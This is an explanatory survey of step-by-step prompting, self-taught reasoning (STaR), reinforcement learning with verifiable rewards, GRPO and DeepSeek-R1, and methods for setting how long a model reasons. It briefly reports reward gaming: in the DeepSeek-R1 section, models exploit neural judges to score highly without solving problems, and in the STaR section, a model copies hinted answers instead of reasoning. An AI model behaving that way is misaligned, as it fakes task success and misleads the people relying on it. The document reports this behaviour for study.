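The third task shows most clearly what goes wrong. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles, going through the list repeatedly and receiving feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o learned the whole list in 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it took 12.5 passes on average and often failed to finish within the limit of 15. It tended to get stuck at eight correct labels, probably because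 it kept relying on the feature that had exceptions. Explicitly telling the model to match licence plates removed the disadvantage, so the problem was the strategy it chose when it reasoned.

On the other three tasks, step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects or none. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions. Human weaknesses are thus a useful but imperfect guide to where step-by-step reasoning might hurt, though still much better than chance. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had run, and none had as large an average performance loss as Liu's six tasks.

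### Models that already reason

Most models now write out steps without a special prompt because developers train them on so many worked solutions. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K: Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics, and two general models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The table includes the best result with eight examples from GSM8K's training set, and the result with eight solutions that the model wrote after the step-by-step instruction.

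| Added to the question | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight examples written by people | 74.2% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight examples written by the model | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

The instruction raises scores by about 2 points for Mathstral and Qwen but by 14 for Llama, which sometimes gives an answer before working on the problem. A gain that large in a model with 8 billion parameters also shows how far the size threshold has fallen since 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the fall to better methods and to fine-tuning on chains of thought.

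Examples written by people now lower the scores of Mathstral and Qwen. Pushkin and colleagues think this is because the models have to imitate an unfamiliar style while they solve the problem. The last row supports this explanation, since the harm largely disappears when the examples are in the model's own style. Some of the reported harm comes from how answers are scored. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in GSM8K's format, but 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model for the final number.

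Reasoning models gain even less from the instruction. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked several models each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly without thinking. The step-by-step prompt raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. It also made the models take 20% to 80% longer.

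Even these small gains are hard to interpret, because the baseline prompt tells models to answer without reasoning, which few users do. Among the models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt added between 4.4 and 13.5 points over direct answers. But many of these models wrote short explanations when given neither instruction, so part of the apparent benefit arises because forbidding steps lowers their scores.

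Step-by-step reasoning also made some models less consistent. It generally raised average accuracy, but the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points. Both can happen because a model that gets an easy question right 98% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. Rare errors on easy questions can therefore lower this share even when gains on hard questions raise average accuracy.

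Newer tests switch a model's built-in reasoning on and off, a much bigger change than adding a sentence to the prompt. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one example, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on most of the tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), reasoning sometimes led a model to do a calculation itself and get it wrong, while the same model with reasoning off used a code tool and got it right.

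### Choosing a prompt

For a base model, worked examples are still the natural choice because they show both the steps and the form of the answer. The examples should resemble the task and end in the kind of answer it requires.

A chat model without built-in reasoning usually needs no examples to reason step by step. Adding "Let's think step by step" takes little effort and is worth trying on any problem with several dependent steps, especially if the model tends to answer first and explain later. Telling the model to give only the answer can seriously hurt accuracy on such problems. If examples are needed to set a format, the model's own correct solutions are safer than solutions in someone else's style.

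With a reasoning model, a clear statement of the problem usually works best without an instruction to reason step by step. Asking for more thought may still help when a product automatically sets how long the model reasons. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes two attempts by ChatGPT-5 to count references. The first took less than 5 seconds and was wrong, while the second took about 400 seconds and was right. The guide recommends telling the model to "think hard", but two conversations are weak evidence. An effort setting, where available, is a more direct control.

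Whether step-by-step prompting helps depends as much on the task as on the model. It is rarely worth the extra time for simple recall and one-step questions, and long calculations are better left to code. For judgements that are hard to put into words, such as matching faces, both direct and stepwise answers are worth testing on a sample of real cases. If the application needs the same answer every time, each case in the sample should be run many times, because an average can hide new mistakes on questions the model used to get right.

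## Training a model on its own successful reasoning

Training can make a model better at step-by-step reasoning, whereas a prompt can only bring it out. But training requires enough good solutions, which take people time and money to write. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) has the model write them itself, starting from a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which produced the current reasoning models, grew out of much the same idea.

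### The STaR loop

The procedure that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, describe has six steps.

1. Put about ten worked examples in front of each training question and have the model write its reasoning and an answer.
2. Keep the solutions whose answers match the answer key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write its reasoning again. This is rationalization.
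4. Keep the new solutions that reach the correct answer, and delete the hint from each question.
5. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept in steps 2 and 4.
6. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

One question in the paper asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. Suppose the model writes that people buy grapes at a fruit market and picks that option. The correct answer is "grocery cart", so the software discards the solution and asks again with that option marked as correct. This time the model writes that the answer should be the place where shoppers put their groceries before they pay, and that a grocery cart fits best. The software keeps this solution but removes the mark, so the training example looks as if the model had solved the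 problem unaided. After fine-tuning, the model may answer this and similar questions correctly without a hint.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model because repeatedly training the same model could make it overfit. Only the collected solutions improve from round to round. After training, the model answers a new question with a single chain of thought, without the answer key or hints.

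### Why it works to keep only correct answers

STaR looks like simple filtering, but it approximates a standard method of reinforcement learning called policy gradient. Let s be a complete solution, with both reasoning and answer, and let p(s | x) be the probability that the model writes s in response to question x. The reward R(s) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The expected reward over all the training questions is then

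J = Σₓ Σₛ p(s | x) R(s).

To raise J, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases J fastest. The reward doesn't depend on the weights, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. So

∇J = Σₓ Σₛ p(s | x) R(s) ∇log p(s | x).

Because each term is weighted by p(s | x), a developer can estimate the inner sum by sampling solutions from the model and averaging R(s) ∇log p(s | x) over them. A wrong solution has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the average. A correct one contributes ∇log p(s | x), which is the change that ordinary fine-tuning on that solution would make.

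STaR departs from the true gradient in several ways. It generates only one solution per question, choosing the most likely token at each step, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy but misses unusual solutions. It takes many training steps on the same batch of solutions, and it starts from the original model even though a later version wrote those solutions. It also trains on hinted solutions, which the model wrote after seeing the answer and might never have produced otherwise.

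### What STaR gained

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR scored almost as high as a GPT-3 model 30 times its size, which reached 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers only. The STaR-trained model also scored higher than GPT-J fine-tuned on answers only, while using fewer of the training questions.

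On GSM8K, worked examples in the prompt did not help a model this small, but STaR more than tripled its score. The hints made little difference, supplying solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems. The run with hints also lasted ten rounds longer, so the hints may not explain the 0.6-point difference between the runs. Even at the end, the model had learned from less than 29% of the training set.

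Hints helped much more with addition. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples. One round of training with hints raised this to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% of one- to five-digit sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, longer than any it had trained on.

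### Lucky guesses and unsolved problems

Without hints, a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, and progress ends when the model stops solving new ones. The model also has to solve some problems at the outset. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition.

Multiple-choice questions have the opposite problem, because a model can answer them correctly without sound reasoning. Suppose a model can work out 40% of five-option questions and guesses the rest. It will guess correctly on a fifth of the remaining 60%, so 12 of every 52 solutions that STaR keeps (23%) will be lucky guesses. With yes-or-no questions, the share rises to 30 in 70, or 43%. GPT-J started at 36.6% on CommonsenseQA, not far above the roughly 30% that simple tricks such as matching similar words can reach.

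Some of the reasoning that GPT-J learned to produce gave no support for its answer. When asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text, it restated the question and answered "meeting" without giving a reason. Still, when crowdworkers compared solutions to questions that GPT-J got right both before and after training, they were 30% more likely to rank the solutions from after training higher.

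Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing the hints with more varied attempts at each hard question, which they produced by making the model's choice of tokens more random. This made the results worse. The model reached more correct answers through bad reasoning and then learned from that reasoning, until its working on addition problems became meaningless.

In some experiments, the training data included hinted questions so that the model would not forget how to use hints, but it learned to copy them instead. For example, when asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, and then answered "train station", the hinted option.

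### A trained judge, and thoughts between words

According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), several later versions of STaR draw more than two solutions per question and omit hints, and some continue training the latest model instead of restarting from the original.

STaR discards wrong solutions, though they can help teach a model to recognise mistakes. *V-STaR* (2024) also fine-tunes the model on correct solutions, but it uses both correct and incorrect ones to train a verifier with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse texts. For each new question, the model writes several solutions and the verifier selects one. V-STaR outperformed STaR in mathematics and programming, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because V-STaR also uses more computation for each answer.

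*Quiet-STaR* (2024) trains a model to reason using ordinary web text instead of questions and answers. As *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) explains, the model writes a short thought after every token, between two special markers whose meaning it learns in training. Training makes thoughts more likely if they help the model predict the text that follows. The model then improves on reasoning tests it never trained for.

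Writing a thought at every token takes a lot of compute. If each thought is ten tokens long, the model writes ten extra tokens for every token of text, whether the next word is hard to predict or obvious. Fast Quiet-STaR therefore trains the model in stages, and the last stage uses reinforcement learning to teach it to predict the text without writing thoughts.

### Learning from failures as well

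Most developers kept the questions with checkable answers but replaced STaR's rounds of filtering with continuous reinforcement learning, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer against a key or runs the model's code on tests, and the model receives a reward of 1 or 0. RLVR still aims to maximise J, but the model now makes many attempts at each question, every update applies to the latest model, and training lowers the probability of the tokens in wrong solutions.

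*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same question with one another. If the attempts receive rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

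Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A correct answer to a hard question thus counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one.

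GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ),

where "clip" holds ρᵢ between the two limits. Once a good solution has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, the model gains nothing by making it likelier still. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

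If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The question then gives GRPO no training signal, just as an unsolved problem gives STaR none when no hint is provided.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that this training could work without any worked solutions. DeepSeek trained its large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format. DeepSeek avoided neural networks for judging the reasoning, because models tend to find ways to get high scores from them without solving the problem.

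Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The cost was about $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the base model.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy improved most at the top difficulty level, from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there.

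The model's chains of thought grew steadily longer during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in total count, partly because there was more text. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000. In one solution, the model interrupted its algebra to write of an "aha moment" and went back over the problem from the start. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. So the developers' settings, as well as the rewards, affected how long the model reasoned.

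R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for sticking to one language. In a step very similar to STaR, the model then wrote several solutions per question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 of these solutions, along with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered reasoning, helpfulness and safety.

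This additional training improved mathematics only slightly. Training on the readable solutions initially lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%, about 2 points above R1-Zero. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%. R1 gained far more on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, where the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller open models on the 800,000 examples. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation.

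### Why the chains grow

The longer chains may partly result from a flaw in GRPO, and not only from the model learning the value of careful thought. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the algorithm averages over the tokens of each attempt, which divides the advantage by the attempt's length. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, each token receives a penalty of 0.00058 when the attempt is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that when it is 10,000 tokens long. GRPO therefore favors longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right, since each token of a short correct answer gets more credit.

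Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias. The standard deviation is 0.5 when eight of 16 attempts are correct, but 0.24 when only one is. The division therefore roughly doubles the harder question's weight relative to the other's, and a very easy question gets the same boost. Liu and colleagues remove both divisions in a version they call Dr. GRPO, which kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer and maintained accuracy.

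Other experiments connect the growth in length to wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect solutions wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were longer than its correct ones. The bias would produce this difference, but so would hard problems, which lead to both longer and worse answers.

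The size of the effect is in dispute. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is small in GRPO, because correct and incorrect attempts usually balance out, and that it matters much more in GSPO, a later algorithm. It is also unclear how much the effect contributed to R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each attempt as a whole and shows no division by length, though this may be a simplification.

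The self-checking was not entirely new either. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions before any reinforcement learning, and it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero did this more often, but its solutions with such phrases were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. (Training a model specifically to correct itself is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

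### New ability or better odds?

If the base model could already check its work, reinforcement learning may only have made it do so more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning hundreds of attempts at each problem and comparing their coverage.

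The trained models clearly solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) at 256 attempts fell.

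For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average accuracy has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each at least once, while the trained model can still solve only one.

A model might reach a correct answer by luck after hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They saw the same overall pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's solutions had higher coverage than its base model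 at every number of attempts, presumably because it learned methods that the base model lacked.

The paper also reports that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the base model could have produced them. This evidence is limited because it comes from only two problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes how Yue and colleagues scored the models. It counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and on this measure the trained models did better at any number of attempts. The objection is fair for mathematics, where Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems by hand, but it doesn't explain the programming results. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also found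 that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the written steps can be checked or that the final answer depends on them.

Another objection is that the training runs were too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let the trained models surpass their base models. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite the 2025 study *ProRL* as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

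Total coverage can also hide gains, because it can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a fair number of them solvable, but as training went on, the model became unable to solve more and more of the problems it used to solve. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

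Some apparent learning is only the model adjusting to the prompt format. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, and 0.0% when the question came in DeepSeek's template with its tags. Reinforcement learning that starts from such a template can produce a large improvement by restoring what the model could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short training mostly has this kind of effect, and that longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

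### How better steps can become new solutions

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a model can reach new solutions by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. A small change in accuracy per step makes a big difference over a long chain. At 90% per step, a model has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing a 100-step solution, so it will almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 98% per step, its chance rises to 13% in a single attempt, even though it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument and finds that models do reach new solutions this way.

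Artificial tasks allow closer study because researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model had learned individual operations and, weakly, some short sequences of them. Reinforcement learning strengthened these pieces and joined them into complete procedures that the model used consistently. This is evidence against the view that training only selects complete solutions the base model already had.

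*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved models' use of reasoning strategies they already had but did not give them new ones. Models were first taught to reason forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or both ways. Reinforcement learning then extended their skill from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine. Models taught both strategies learned when to use each. Those taught only one never acquired the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that training changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

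A model may need outside help to learn a strategy it lacks. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then ran GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics tests, coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered coverage by an average of 0.5 points, but its effect varied widely. It raised one Qwen model's coverage on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, and cut a Llama model's coverage on MATH500, a sample of the MATH problems, from 73.6% to 55.4%.

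With the teacher's help, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had originally failed, and lost 38 they had solved before. This is good evidence that a few outside solutions can restart stalled training, much as hints did in STaR, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can discover by itself. The starting scores are also puzzling. One of the five models had already trained on R1's reasoning, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH500. Such models normally do far better, so some of the failures may have come from the format or length of the answers rather than a lack of ability.

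The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable by improving and combining skills the base model already has, but there is little sign that it creates a strategy from nothing. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and several used artificial tasks, so the results could differ for much larger models trained for much longer. The gain in single-attempt accuracy is valuable either way to someone who asks a question once, but the loss of coverage matters more to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and reliably check them.

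## Setting how long a reasoning model thinks

Training determines when a reasoning model usually stops thinking, but that point doesn't suit every question or every user. Software can change how long the model thinks by editing its text as it writes or by limiting how much earlier reasoning it keeps in memory. Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction about length. Most users know only this last method, which they see as an effort setting in a menu.

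### Cutting reasoning off or extending it

Budget forcing changes only the text. The software can block the token that ends the reasoning and add "Wait" so that the model continues. It can also insert that token when the model reaches a limit, sometimes with the words "Final Answer:", so that the model has to answer with whatever it has so far. In an example from *s1*, a model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model went through the letters again and found three.

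That model, s1-32B, learned to reason at length from only 1,000 examples. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. They drew most of the final 1,000 from this pool, favoring questions that had needed long reasoning. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, but the researchers kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

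This training produced most of the improvement. The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME before training and 15 after, and budget forcing raised the number to 17. Budget forcing also raised the GPQA Diamond score from 56.6% to 59.6%. The gains flattened by the sixth "Wait".

The choice of word may not matter much. Adding "Wait" twice helped the model solve one more AIME problem, while adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice gave no improvement, but a difference of one problem is too small to show that "Wait" works better. All three words gave the same score on GPQA Diamond.

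Asking in the prompt for a certain length was much less reliable. When the prompt set a maximum number of tokens, s1-32B kept to it in only two of five test runs, because it couldn't count tokens. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model wrote fewer steps but made each one longer.

### Keeping less of the reasoning in memory

A model that has to continue too many times starts repeating itself instead of reasoning, and its accuracy falls. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) suspect that attention breaks down as the text fills with thoughts that repeat or contradict one another. Their method, Min-Seek, removes most of those thoughts from the model's memory.

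This memory is the KV cache. Each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token so far, a key and a value, so that attention can read them instead of recalculating them. Min-Seek keeps the entries for the question, the model's first thought, and the shortest thought added since then. A thought here is the text the model writes between one "Wait" and the next.

In the paper's example, the question takes 200 tokens, the first thought takes 400, and the next four take 400, 300, 400 and 250. The 300-token thought replaces the 400-token one before it. Min-Seek discards the next thought because it is longer, and the 250-token thought then replaces the 300-token one. The text is now 1,950 tokens long, but the memory holds only 850. Min-Seek also renumbers the positions so that the model treats these 850 tokens as one continuous text.

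The method keeps the shortest thought because earlier studies, including *s1*, found that correct answers tend to come from shorter reasoning than wrong ones. This is probably because a model that has made a mistake spends a long time trying to recover. Discarded thoughts can still have some influence, since the model wrote each new thought with an earlier one in memory and could carry over anything useful.

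Metel and colleagues tested two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Budget forcing worked best with two added thoughts, when average accuracy was 6.9% above normal for the smaller model and 9.0% above for the larger. With Min-Seek, accuracy settled at 13.7% above normal for the smaller model and a little over 9.5% above for the larger when the limit was 100 thoughts or more.

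On the larger model, Min-Seek was hardly better than budget forcing with the best number of thoughts. Its main advantage is that nobody has to find that number in advance. It is also faster, as budget forcing took 44% longer on the larger model and 29% longer on the smaller one. But the researchers ran each setting only once. They also stopped adding thoughts after about 32,768 tokens, so the tests don't show whether a model stays stable over much longer chains. Min-Seek also needs direct access to the KV cache, so it can't be used with models offered only through an API.

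### Continuing from a summary

An ordinary chain of thought has to fit within the model's context limit, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. When *s1* prompted its model to use up to 512 steps, the model exceeded this limit on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and its score dropped sharply.

Compaction avoids the limit by replacing earlier reasoning with a summary. Metel and colleagues describe InftyThink, a 2025 method that fine-tunes a model to write a stretch of reasoning and then summarise it. The next prompt contains only the original question and the summary, and the model continues from there.

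Suppose the question and each summary take 500 tokens each, and each stretch of reasoning takes 7,500. After 20 rounds the model has written 150,000 tokens of reasoning, but its context has never held more than 9,000 tokens. This also saves computation, because attention over the 20 short contexts needs only about a fourteenth as many comparisons between positions as attention over one chain of 150,000 tokens.

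How well this works depends on what later steps need. A model tracking five cups through a list of swaps needs only the current row. In a long proof or a large program, almost any earlier detail might matter later, and the model can't use a result that the summary left out.

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a separate model mark the parts of an agent's reasoning that only repeated earlier text or added padding. An agent is a model that works on a task by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Deleting 41% to 46% of the reasoning while the agent, Kimi K3, was working hardly changed its performance on two tests.

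On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, Zeng and colleagues found that deleting the marked parts of the reasoning significantly changed the agent's next action in 3.0% of turns, which is no more than their statistical test would flag by chance. Deleting all the earlier reasoning changed it in 25.0% of turns, so the unmarked reasoning did matter. But on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, deleting just the marked parts after the first turn cut the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%.

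Developers already use compaction for agents with long tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek ran its model, which can take in a million tokens, on a security test inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, specifically because of how Claude Code compacts a session.

### Training a model to follow an effort setting

An effort setting is a word or number in the prompt that training has linked to a typical amount of reasoning. OpenAI trained its open models to respond to keywords such as "Reasoning: low", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) describes the different methods other developers use. Qwen3's reasoning is interrupted when it reaches a budget, which is the same method as budget forcing. DeepSeek-V4 learned from several specialist models, each trained with a different length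 penalty. Kimi K3 lost reward during training whenever it exceeded a token budget for the problem.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives a full recipe. During reinforcement learning, the prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the reward for each attempt includes the term

−min(C, k(b) × ℓ / L),

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest possible deduction. The penalty rate falls as the requested effort rises:

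k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min) / τ).

Here k₀ is the rate at b_min, the lowest effort used in training, and τ controls how quickly the rate falls.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, L is 10,000 tokens, k₀ is 0.4, and both b_min and τ are 25. At effort 25, another 5,000 tokens of reasoning add a penalty of 0.2, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. At effort 100, the same tokens add a penalty of 0.01, so an improvement of one percentage point is enough. Training compares each attempt only with others at the same effort level.

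DeepSeek's API offers three levels, and "low" is 50 on this scale, "high" is 75 and "max" is 100. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 82.4% to 90.6%, for about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Most of the improvement came by the 60–80 range. (A later section looks at curves of accuracy against tokens.)

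The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of an effort input and a length penalty. Thinking Machines warns in *Thinking effort*, the documentation for its Inkling model, that a higher effort value does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response. Inkling's scale runs from 0 to just under 1, and a value of 0 discourages reasoning but does not prevent it.

The level names mean different things at different companies. Inkling's "high" is 0.9 on its own scale, and DeepSeek's is 75 out of 100. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts roughly five or six settings for each of the three GPT-5.6 models.

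### Whether a higher setting solves more

Someone who gets a correct answer at a high setting can't tell whether a lower one would have done just as well. Sun and colleagues therefore ran eight models on the same tasks at every effort level they could afford. They used AIME 2026 with ten attempts per problem, GPQA Diamond with four attempts per question, the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The models worked as agents on the last two benchmarks and tried each task once per level. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were tested only up to "xhigh" because "max" was too expensive.

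The table shows accuracy at the lowest level with reasoning switched on and at the highest level tested. For GLM-5.2, that lowest level is called "high".

| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 65.2% → 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 49.4% → 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3% | 57.3% → 75.3% |
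| GLM-5.2 | 86.3% → 90.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 31.5% → 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 77.5% → 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3% → 95.3% | 56.2% → 69.7% |

More effort raised the score in 13 of these 16 comparisons, often by a lot. But models also failed many tasks at a higher effort level that they had solved at a lower one, which the averages don't show. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium than at low, but it also failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low.

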